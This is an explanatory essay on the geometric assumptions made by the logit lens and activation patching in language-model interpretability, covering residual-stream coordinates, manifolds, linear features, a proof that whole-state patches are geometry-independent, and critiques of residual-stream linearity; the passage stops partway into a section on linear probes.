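# What geometric assumptions the logit lens and activation patching actually make

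## What the two methods compute, and four kinds of geometric assumption

The logit lens and activation patching are methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's output by the computation inside it. The logit lens turns an intermediate state of a language model into a ranked list of words. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. Neither method requires extra training, unlike a probe (a small classifier that picks out a property from internal states) or a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary that rewrites a state as a sum of a few directions). Whether they make assumptions about how the model arranges information in space depends on what each one computes and which assumption is meant, although needing no training can make both look free of such assumptions.

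### The residual stream and the logit lens

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 uses 1,600 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A stack of layers then revises each vector. A layer adds to the vector and does not overwrite it, and researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

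h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the state at layer l and F is whatever that layer computes. F contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feedforward block (often "MLP"), which works on one position at a time. It differs from layer to layer, and the notation leaves out its dependence on the other positions.

Two steps follow the last layer. The first is a normalisation that rescales the state. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned weights, while Llama 2 and other newer models skip the subtraction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rescaling geometrically, as placing every state on a sphere of fixed radius. This removes differences in length, so only the state's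 direction affects the output. The second step is the unembedding, a matrix W with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised state with a token's column is that token's score, or logit, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

Since every layer only adds, one can write the model's output starting from any intermediate state:

logits = Norm( h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … ) W

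The logit lens keeps the first term in the bracket and sets all the later updates to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = Norm( h(l) ) W

That is the whole method. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* and tried it on GPT-2. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of the right grammatical kind, and the guesses then approached the final answer, often long before the last layer. In one exception, the test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it without the last word. The model correctly predicted a second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's list only in the very last layers, so the information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the model in a form the lens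 did not show.

### One patching experiment

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard protocol, which uses two prompts and three runs. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt changes only the landmark, to give "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

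In the clean run, the experimenter feeds the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its internal states. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt without intervention, which gives a baseline. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites its state at one chosen place with the one saved from the clean run. The model then recomputes everything downstream.

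Patching experiments usually measure the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The patch has closed 6 of the 8 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the normalised effect is 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A sweep repeats this for every layer, position or component of interest.

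In *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool that offers both methods to non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply both to the same vector, the state at the token "Tower" after layer 20. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Inserting that state at the same layer into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens shows which tokens the vector lies closest to, while patching shows how the rest of the model uses it.

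Copying clean states into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted states into a clean run to test whether the clean state was necessary for the behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that the two are not symmetric, and illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If random words replace both in the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Of the head and the neuron, denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone doesn't bring back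 the answer while "Peace" is still corrupted.

Experimenters also choose how much to replace. The coarsest option is a whole-state patch, which swaps the full residual-stream vector at one layer and position. A component patch swaps only what one attention head or one feedforward block adds to the stream, and finer versions go down to a single neuron. Path patching restricts the change further, to what one component passes directly to another. A subspace patch works inside the vector: it swaps the part of a state that lies along chosen directions and leaves the rest in place. For a single direction u of length one, a target state t and a source state s, the patched state p is

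p = t − (t·u)u + (s·u)u

The formula replaces the target's component along u with the source's. One way to find u is distributed alignment search, which trains the subspace so that swapping it changes one chosen variable.

The replacement can also come from a source other than a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the state with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the average state over a dataset. Another variant creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words.

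### Basis, distribution, manifold and linear feature

The geometric vocabulary is easier to follow in two dimensions. If the residual stream held two numbers instead of 1,600, every state would be a point on a sheet of graph paper.

A basis is the pair of axes used to write down the point. Rotating the axes changes the point's coordinates without moving the point. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the choice of axes is in principle arbitrary for a transformer. Every part that reads from or writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix, so one could transform the whole stream and adjust all the matrices to compensate, and the model would compute the same function with different coordinates. LayerNorm is a slight exception, because it treats the individual coordinates separately. A coordinate therefore gets its meaning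 only from the matrices that act on it.

If we run the model on a lot of ordinary text and plot every state at one layer as a dot, the cloud of dots shows the activation distribution. A point where dots almost never fall is off-distribution. It is still a valid pair of numbers, so the next layer will compute an output from it.

The cloud of dots often does not fill the page. If the dots stand for months, for example, they might lie on a ring of radius 3 around the origin, with January at (3, 0), April at (0, 3) and July at (−3, 0). The ring is a manifold, here a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional space. The midpoint between January and July is the origin, which corresponds to no month. A subspace patch can also produce a point off the ring. With January as the target, April as the source and the vertical axis as u, the formula gives (3, 3), which is about 4.2 from the origin and corresponds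 to no month, even though both original states lie on the ring.

A linear feature is simpler. If formality of style increased steadily towards the right of the page, "right" would be the formality direction, and the distance along it would give the degree of formality. No single direction runs from January through to December when the months lie on a ring, but a straight line can still split the ring into winter and summer. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) points out that, in general, classes can be linearly separable even though the surface they lie on is curved. The success of a linear probe therefore does not show that the representation is flat.

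### What people mean by a "manifold assumption"

The phrase covers several claims, of very different strength.

The oldest assumption is a general hypothesis about data and the networks that process them. Under this hypothesis, the activity of many units lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are units. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) reviews the hypothesis for both brains and artificial networks. It specifies little about the surface's shape and nothing about particular concepts.

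*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports measurements from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families of language models. Their hidden states were found to lie near a surface of roughly 15 to 22 dimensions, with uniformly low curvature, inside spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. Here "manifold" means one surface for all the states, which is the meaning closest to the worry that a patch might push a state "off the manifold".

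Other work uses "manifold" for a single quantity or concept. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model keeps a count to decide where to break a line, and describes the count as a position on a rippled curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats weekdays, colours and temperatures similarly. A model could have many such curves at once, and a state could lie on one of them while being unusual in other respects.

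Sometimes researchers construct the manifold themselves. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a smooth curve to averaged states and calls it the "activation manifold" for a task. For a task whose answers are days of the week, it compresses the states to 64 dimensions, averages all those for which the right answer is Wednesday, does the same for the other days, and draws a spline through the averages. The curve between two days is an interpolation, so it need not pass through any state that the model has produced.

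Papers also disagree about what curvature implies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* places such curves outside the scope of the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models encode features as directions and add them up. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that the curves are compatible with the hypothesis, because a set of straight features that tend to fire together can trace out a curved shape. So "the method assumes a manifold" and "the method assumes linearity" can both be true, and neither is precise enough to test.

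### Four assumptions

The geometric assumptions of the logit lens and activation patching fall into four kinds, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

**Layers share coordinates.** The logit lens applies the same matrix W at every depth. For its output to mean what it appears to mean, the direction that stands for "Paris" at the last layer must also stand for "Paris" at layer 20. *interpreting GPT* already described how this could fail. A model might rotate its vectors at each layer without losing information or changing the function it computes, and its middle states would then make no sense when multiplied by W. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states the assumption in matrix form by comparing the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies a state by a matrix describing its average first-order effect on the final state. The logit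 lens is the special case in which that matrix is the identity. The tuned lens replaces the assumption with a trained map for each layer. Ordinary patching inserts a vector at the same layer it came from, so it does not depend on shared coordinates in the same way.

**An altered state stays on-distribution.** A patched run is evidence of how the model normally works only if the later layers respond to the altered state as they would in normal use. The state itself can be abnormal, like the point (3, 3) above, or it can be normal but abnormal for its surroundings. For example, a whole-state patch inserts a vector that the model did produce, but the neighbouring positions still encode the Colosseum. The logit lens makes a similar assumption, because the final normalisation and W ordinarily receive only last-layer states. Belrose and colleagues point out that an earlier state may be unlike these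 if the skipped updates are far from zero on average.

**Separate effects add.** A sweep patches one component at a time and produces a list of effects. Someone who treats the list as a division of credit assumes that the effect of patching A and B together equals the sum of their separate effects. The architecture partly supports this assumption, since the final state is a sum of everything the components wrote into it. Ferrando and colleagues use that sum to split each logit into direct contributions, one per component. The split is exact if the scale factor in the final normalisation is treated as a constant, but it covers only what a component sends straight to the output. Patching measures the total effect, including whatever passes through later layers, which are not linear. The part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model is an interaction effect,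 and effects are approximately additive only if interaction effects are small.

**Features are straight directions.** Under the linear representation hypothesis, the property being studied has one fixed direction, and distance along it is the property's strength. This assumption is built into the logit lens through the columns of W, because each token's score is a dot product with one fixed vector. In a subspace patch, it comes from the choice of u. A whole-state patch involves no choice of direction, but the experimenter can reintroduce the assumption afterwards by describing the copied vector as carrying "the location direction" when the patch established only that the whole vector was enough to change the answer.

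## The case that both methods assume little about geometry

Probes and sparse autoencoders require the researcher to assume what a feature looks like before seeing any results. The logit lens and activation patching need no labels or list of features, so a researcher can use them without first deciding whether the model stores months on a ring, along a line or in some shape nobody has thought of. The argument that these methods assume little about geometry is good for the lens and considerably stronger for patching, where part of it can be proved.

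### The model's own readout

The final normalisation and the unembedding W are parts of the model that training shaped to turn states into words, and no researcher chose them to fit a hypothesis. In GPT-2 the same matrix also turns the input tokens into the first vectors, so W links vectors to tokens at both ends of the residual stream. The lens applies W to the states in between.

nostalgebraist first demonstrated the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* by running the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early prediction was "oreceptor" and the final one was the correct "oregressive". After "175", the early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma. Both were wrong, since the text has "billion", but "million" is a sensible intermediate prediction. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked high in the vocabulary.

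After the first layer, the lens's distribution already resembled the final output more than the input token. This puzzled nostalgebraist, because a gradual change seemed more natural. Readers suggested also measuring the distance from the input's side. The jump then looked smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, well above the bottom of the list. A commenter added that a paper on BERT, an older language model, had introduced nearly the same technique a few months earlier.

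nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect W to give meaningful results at a middle layer. First, each layer adds to its input, so it can leave the vector unchanged by adding zero, and the stream tends to keep its coordinates unless changing them is useful. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller for many small changes than for one large one. If a single change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The model should therefore move towards its answer a little at a time. When a reader asked why the dimensions should keep their meaning from layer to layer, the whole reply was that the model has residual connections.

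A little algebra supports this reply. Rotating the whole residual stream changes nothing if every matrix compensates, and *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers for large models, specifies that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation R. The unembedding then becomes RᵀW, and the lens gives

Norm(hR) RᵀW = Norm(h) R RᵀW = Norm(h) W

which is what it gave before. (This holds for the newer normalisation without mean subtraction, once one folds its learned weights into the neighbouring matrices.) So the lens does not depend on the arbitrary choice of axes for the stream as a whole. Nor does a different scale at each depth matter, as Mazaheri notes in *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), because the normalisation removes it.

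To rotate the representation at only one layer, that layer would have to cancel the old vector, which the residual connection carries forward, and write a rotated copy. This is possible, but there is no obvious reason training would produce it. This argument is about what training tends to do, and the logit lens's output is less readable on some other model families.

### A proof for whole-state patches

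The argument for patching doesn't need to rely on what training tends to do. At a given layer and token position, let t be the state in the run that receives the patch, s the state in the source run, and c everything else the later layers receive in the receiving run. Let B be the computation those later layers perform. The ordinary output is B(t, c), and patching the whole state changes it to B(s, c).

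Now build a second model that stores the same information in a different form. Take any invertible map φ from vectors to vectors, meaning that no two vectors go to the same place and one can always recover the original. It may rotate the space, stretch it or bend it. The second model applies φ to the state at the chosen place and undoes it before the next layer, so its later computation is

B′(x, c) = B(φ⁻¹(x), c)

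On ordinary text the two models are indistinguishable from outside:

B′(φ(t), c) = B(φ⁻¹(φ(t)), c) = B(t, c)

Patch the second model in the same way. The source state is now φ(s), and the experimenter copies all of it:

B′(φ(s), c) = B(φ⁻¹(φ(s)), c) = B(s, c)

The patched outputs agree too, for every pair of prompts and every φ.

The map φ can distort the space in any way. Suppose it worked like an encryption key and scattered neighbouring states to opposite ends of the space. No straight features or smooth curves would survive, and distances would be meaningless. The patch would still copy the encrypted vector, the next step would decrypt it, and "Rome" would change to "Paris". The result of a whole-state patch therefore can't depend on whether the features at that layer are linear or lie on a manifold of a particular shape. Because the result would be the same under every geometry, it also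 isn't evidence that the features are linear or have any other particular geometry.

The logit lens fails this test. If we apply a change of coordinates φ to the layer 20 activations h and undo it before layer 21, the model's answers and the patching results do not change, but the lens now multiplies φ(h) by an unembedding matrix that was not made for the new coordinates. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for invertible linear maps, showing that the token predictions stay the same once the unembedding is changed to match, but the logit lens keeps the original unembedding.

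### Why the proof does not cover subspace patches

The cancellation works because the experimenter replaces the whole state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a more general patch, which applies an invertible map to the state, replaces some of the resulting numbers with the source's, and then applies the inverse. The choice of map has no effect if all the numbers are replaced, but it matters if only some are, because the map determines which part of the state gets replaced.

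The ring of months shows how much this matters. With January at (3, 0) and April at (0, 3), copying April's vertical coordinate into January gave (3, 3), which is not a month. If we instead describe the same two points by distance from the origin and angle, they become (3, 0°) and (3, 90°), and copying April's second coordinate into January gives (3, 90°), which is April. Both descriptions contain the same information, and the instruction "copy the second number" is the same in both cases.

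Linear changes of coordinates can also change the result of a patch. If the first coordinate x becomes x + y and y stays the same, January is still (3, 0) and April becomes (3, 3). Copying April's first coordinate into January gives (0, 0), the centre of the ring, in the original coordinates, but leaves January unchanged in the new ones. The direction of the patch is (1, 0) in both systems, but the directions at right angles to it differ, and a subspace patch has to leave the component at right angles unchanged. A rotation doesn't change the result if one rotates the chosen direction too, since rotations preserve right angles.

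Other tools that work with directions depend on coordinates in a similar way. *Steering* adds a chosen vector v to a state to change the model's behaviour in a particular way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if an invertible matrix A re-expresses the states, the experimenter must add Av instead of v to get the same effect. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested a simple case on real models by shuffling the coordinates of the residual stream and flipping some of their signs, with matching changes to the weights. Across seven architectures, the logits changed by at most 0.00013. Steering still worked once Sweeney transformed the vectors to match, but the lists of the ten most important coordinates before and after the change had no members in common.

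A partial patch can be made to show almost anything if one can freely choose a curved map to re-express the state. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some map will make a network that solves a task appear to implement any algorithm for that task. The proof doesn't establish whether one could learn such a map from limited data, so they also trained maps on networks completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They tested whether swapping part of the re-expressed state changed the answer as a simple algorithm about name order predicted. It did 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Straight maps came close to this only in the fully trained model. Restricting the maps to straight ones is therefore a substantive assumption, and without some such restriction a successful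 partial patch means very little.

A whole-state patch can be written as a subspace patch without adding a geometric assumption. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) writes it this way. If the columns of P are the chosen orthonormal directions, the patched state is t + (s − t)PPᵀ, which equals s when P is the identity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) unifies many forms of patching under the assumption that subspaces are the basic units of representation. That assumption is empty for a whole-state patch, because the full space contains every state in any coordinates and the experimenter doesn't have to choose a subspace.

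### Moving a request from one prompt to another

Variengien and Winsor (2025) found in *Look Before You Leap* that whole-state patches can do something more interesting than break the model or copy a finished answer across. If they couldn't, the proof would be of little use. The study tested 18 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 datasets in six domains, including question answering, translation, factual recall and code. Every prompt has a context (a story, say) and a request about it, and within a dataset any request makes sense with any context.

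Suppose the first prompt contains a story set in Valencia and a question about the city, while the second contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the main character. Variengien and Winsor copied the full residual-stream vector at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, using 100 randomly chosen pairs of prompts for each task. In Pythia-2.8b, the model still answered "Bob" after a patch before layer 13. A patch after layer 27 carried over the finished answer, and the model mostly answered "Valencia". With a patch around layers 15 and 16, the model answered "Paris" as accurately as it normally answers an unpatched question. Neither prompt alone leads to that answer; the later layers had applied the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story.

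Variengien and Winsor kept only the 106 model-task pairs in which the model already succeeded more than 70% of the time. At the best layer in 98 of these pairs, the model gave this combined answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a correct one. The effect appeared in every model. It also persisted when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector held more than surface wording.

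The exceptions were mostly large models on an induction task, where the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor suggest, but did not test, that large models carry out both steps of this simple task in overlapping layers, so there is no layer where the request is complete but the lookup has not begun. If they are right, the patch failed because a whole-state patch needs the information to be in one place at one time, which is an assumption about location rather than the shape of the representation.

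Patching might produce the right answer through an abnormal process, so Variengien and Winsor compared patched runs with natural ones in Pythia-2.8b. They patched a request for the character's name into prompts that asked for the season. The model then gave the name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. As a control, they wrote ordinary prompts that asked for the name in the same stories. Attention to the correct word was 7% weaker after patching than in the control, and the attention heads' direct contribution to the answer was 11% weaker. This is good evidence that the later layers were working more or less normally, though it comes from one model and one kind of task.

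One result from the same case study favours copying the whole state. Variengien and Winsor tested the plausible idea that a request only determines where the model attends. They forced every attention head to attend to the story as it would for the name question, but the name's probability reached only 0.14. Something else in the vector also mattered, and the whole-state patch had copied it even though no one knew what it was.

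Mazaheri reports a similar effect in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model from 2026. Each prompt contained a passage in some language and its own random table assigning symbols to languages. After a patch, the predicted answer was the symbol that the receiving prompt's table assigned to the source prompt's language. That symbol appeared nowhere in the source prompt, so the model couldn't have copied it from there. Patches up to layer 33 had no measurable effect of this kind. With patches at layer 36, the model chose the predicted symbol about 11 percentage points more often than the average wrong one, a much weaker effect than in the retrieval study. Patches at later layers increasingly destroyed the model's ability to answer.

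Copying the whole state also copies information that doesn't fit the new prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) compares whole-state patches with patches along a probe's direction in multiple-choice questions, at the line breaks between options. In one condition, the option texts had moved but the experimenters matched states by option letter. The whole-state patch then reproduced the clean behaviour of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less faithfully than the single-direction patch did. It worked better in Qwen3-8B. So although whole-state patching makes the fewest assumptions about features, it is not always the cleanest experiment.

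The proof covers what happens when one copies a vector. It does not cover the resulting mixture, where the later layers receive one position from one prompt and the rest from another. Nor does it cover the inference from "this vector changed the answer" to "this vector contains the request". Copying a vector requires no assumptions about feature geometry, but it is still an open question whether the conclusions researchers draw from it do.

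## The case that the assumptions enter with the conclusions

One can accept the proof about whole-state patches and still think that geometric assumptions enter when a researcher interprets the result. On this view, a researcher who sees that a vector changed the answer can conclude that the model stores the location in that vector only by adding a premise about how the model arranges information or how its later layers respond to it.

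*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general form of this view, using refusal as its example. Even if the experiments are flawless, predicting from a layer's states whether a model will refuse a request shows only that refusal is decodable at that layer, which doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there. Similarly, if changing the states changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, since another route through the model might do the same job.

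The logit lens assumes that a matrix made for the last layer should work on earlier ones. People often infer this from the architecture, reasoning that layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream is linear. John Hewitt argues against this reasoning.

### Why a sum of layer outputs is not linear in a useful sense

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". They describe each layer as reading from the stream through one matrix and writing to it through another. Multiplying an early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights therefore shows how much of the early layer's output the later one reads. The models they analysed in detail had at most two layers and no feedforward blocks, and they left out normalisation.

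In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. He starts from something nobody disputes. The state at any layer is the sum of everything the earlier layers added, so it is a linear combination of those contributions, each with weight 1. (The full sum also includes the token's original embedding. Hewitt's formula omits it, which makes no difference to the argument.)

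Now suppose an experimenter adds a vector v to the state at layer q, as in steering. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, one could predict the change at a later layer l from v alone. But every layer after q now receives a different input and computes a different output. If h′ stands for the altered states, then

h′(l) = h(l) + v + [F(h′(q)) − F(h(q))] + … + [F(h′(l−1)) − F(h(l−1))]

The vector v is still there, but so are the changes in every later layer's output. Those changes depend on v, on the state that received it and, through attention, on the other tokens.

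A stream of two numbers with one later layer is enough to show the effect. The layer leaves the first number, x, unchanged and adds ReLU(x − 2) to the second, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. We add v = (2, 0) before the layer.

| Starting state | After the layer, without v | After the layer, with v | v arrives as |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
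| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (5, 3) | (2, 2) |

The layer turned v into three different vectors, depending on the starting state, whereas a matrix would have turned it into the same vector every time. Doubling v doesn't double its effect either. Adding (4, 0) to (1, 0) gives (5, 3) after the layer, a change of (4, 3), but twice the earlier change would be (4, 2). The layer also makes the logit lens disagree with the model's output. If the second number is the score of some token, the lens gives that token 0 when applied to (5, 0) before the layer, while the model gives it 3.

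Hewitt adds that the sum does not depend on residual connections. In an ordinary network, where each layer replaces the previous output, the state after ten layers is also a weighted sum of all ten outputs, with weight 1 on the last and 0 on the rest. If such a sum made transformers deeply linear, every neural network would be too.

He is right about linearity, but the comparison omits a difference between the architectures. In a residual network, v stays in the later sum with a weight of 1, whereas in an ordinary network it influences later layers only through its effect on the next layer. Elhage and colleagues similarly write that information stays in the stream unless a layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints of this deletion, including feedforward neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. So the architecture carries v forward by default, but what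 later layers do with it depends on their learned weights.

### A misplaced normalisation and an apparent counterexample

One detail of the note doesn't match standard models. Hewitt writes the feedforward block as

MLP(x) = Norm( W₂ σ(W₁ x) )

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. This puts the normalisation at the end. In the common "pre-norm" design it comes at the start, and the block computes W₂ σ(W₁ Norm(x)).

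Because of this difference, a block's output in a pre-norm model is a linear combination of the vectors its neurons write. This contradicts one of his supporting points, that the output is not such a combination because the normalisation comes afterwards. The argument about v still holds, because it relies only on each neuron's activation depending non-linearly on the state. The two-number layer above, for example, has no normalisation.

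Normalising the input also adds a non-linearity, as Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Doubling a state leaves its normalised version unchanged, whereas a linear function would double its output. Elhage and colleagues treat normalisation as linear "up to" a scale factor, which is fair for a single input but not when an intervention changes the factor.

Golden's main result is compatible with non-linearity, though it could look like a counterexample to all this. For Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other open models, Golden found matrices that turn the input embeddings into the model's predicted output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The method freezes the normalisation scales, the attention patterns and the non-linear parts of the feedforward blocks at the values they take on one input. The matrices therefore work only for that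 input, and the match fails even for its close neighbours. The two-number layer shows how a matrix can match a non-linear function at one input. Multiplying the first number by 0.6 gives the correct second number, 3, at (5, 0), but at (3, 0) it gives 1.8 instead of 1.

### The reply Hewitt grants

Hewitt concludes that the lens does not automatically give a valid picture of the word a model is about to produce. That, he writes, would require linearity between the middle layers and the last one. But linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary. If the later layers amounted to a rotation, they would be linear and the lens would still give nonsense. The lens could also work with very non-linear later layers, provided their updates hardly changed the ranking of the tokens. It needs the layers to share coordinates. The architecture neither guarantees this nor rules it out, but researchers can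 measure how far layers drift from shared coordinates.

He also grants that these tools often work. Steering, for example, can change behaviour in ways that correspond to high-level concepts. He thinks residual connections very likely make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, which may explain why the tools work. He objects to citing the architecture as a reason to trust a method before anyone has tested it. He thinks a good test would be whether steering beats prompting or another round of reinforcement learning.

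Hewitt's explanation, like nostalgebraist's original defence of the lens, is a prediction about what training does. Residual connections don't guarantee that the lens will give readable output, since its output is less readable on some models that have them than on GPT-2.

The argument is weaker against activation patching. Steering and the lens both go wrong if later layers transform a vector in unexpected ways. A patching experiment runs those layers and measures their effect, so non-linearity becomes a problem only when someone interprets the measurement.

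### What the usual conclusions need

Researchers describe lens results in weaker and stronger terms. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the lens output the model's prediction at a layer, "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream". With that condition, the statement is true by construction. Without it, the statement also assumes that the hidden state is in a format suited to the output layer, a premise that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states explicitly.

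Many of the more interesting uses of the lens depend on that premise. *MicroLens* (2026) notes that researchers have used lens readings to argue that multilingual models pass through English and that models work out multi-step questions internally. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens on character-counting tasks to find where in the model the correct answer is suppressed. A change of coordinates at some layer could also make the correct answer's score fall there, so the lens reliably locates the suppression only if the premise holds.

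A positive logit lens result can partly support the assumption it relies on. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the lens to test whether a state already contains an intermediate result of a repeated polynomial calculation, by checking how much probability the known correct value receives. If the correct value consistently ranked first, chance would be a poor explanation, and the match would itself be evidence that the unembedding can read that layer. A low probability is ambiguous because the value may be missing, or it may be present in a form the unembedding doesn't pick up, as with the second "plasma" in nostalgebraist's test. Even a high probability has a limit, since later layers may overwrite an earlier layer's top token, as Lincroft and colleagues note.

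Even when the coordinates match, a high lens score doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, and applies the lens to the final layer's state after each pass. Every decoded state comes from the same layer, so shared coordinates are more plausible than usual. The paper still takes a high score as evidence only that the state aligns with the model's readout, and it separately tests whether the model uses the information by intervening on the states.

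Activation patching also needs assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026) list three in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*: the components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the output metric must reflect the property of interest. Unlike the assumption about the metric, the one about dormant circuits has geometric content, because a circuit can be silent on every ordinary state and still respond to a state the model would never produce. Under the definition in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, such a hidden pathway can be a single unit, a direction or a whole subcircuit. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a patch can reproduce an output through components that are normally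 disconnected or dormant. Liu (2026) planted pathways of this kind in pretrained models for *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Whether they are a problem depends on the claim, and they needn't concern someone who only wants to change the model's answer.

When researchers add up the effects of single components, whether the total is complete depends on geometry. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's interaction effect is zero if the later layers respond linearly, apart from a constant, over the range of states involved. The non-linearity that Hewitt describes can therefore stop separate effects from adding up. In the two-number layer, suppose the state is (1, 0) and two attention heads can each add (1, 0). Either head alone leaves the second number at 0, but both together raise it to 1.

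The more ambitious claim that a model implements a particular algorithm needs the restriction on maps discussed earlier, and Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma in choosing one. Allowing only linear maps may exclude information the model stores nonlinearly. If nonlinear maps are allowed, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map can be.

Papers seldom state premises like these. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on them. Six discussed some of their assumptions and four stated none. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the main texts. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than the method supports. Some of that gap probably comes from wording, since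 they judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely.

The table pairs four common conclusions with what the experiment establishes by itself and what the conclusion needs in addition.

| Conclusion | What the experiment establishes | Premise the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The model already predicts X at layer 12" | X ranks first when the final normalisation and unembedding act on the layer 12 state | Layer 12 shares the final layer's coordinates, at least for the directions that matter to X and its rivals |
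| "This state carries the fact in normal operation" | Copying the state into another run changes the answer | The later layers treat the patched state as they treat ordinary ones, and no hidden pathway produces the change |
| "These five heads account for the behaviour" | Patching any one of the five heads has a large effect | Separate effects add up, and no head outside the five contributes or can take over |
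| "X is absent here" | The lens ranks X low, or patching the component changes nothing | For the lens, any form in which the layer could store X would raise X's score. For patching, no backup component hides the effect |

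## The case for assuming linear features openly, as probes and dictionaries do

One can address Lin and Liu's complaint about unstated premises by using methods whose formulas contain the main geometric premise. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders assume that features are straight directions, and researchers who train them can measure how well the model's states fit that assumption. The logit lens makes much the same assumption but provides no such measurement.

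### What the two formulas assume

A linear probe gives a state h the score

score = w·h + b

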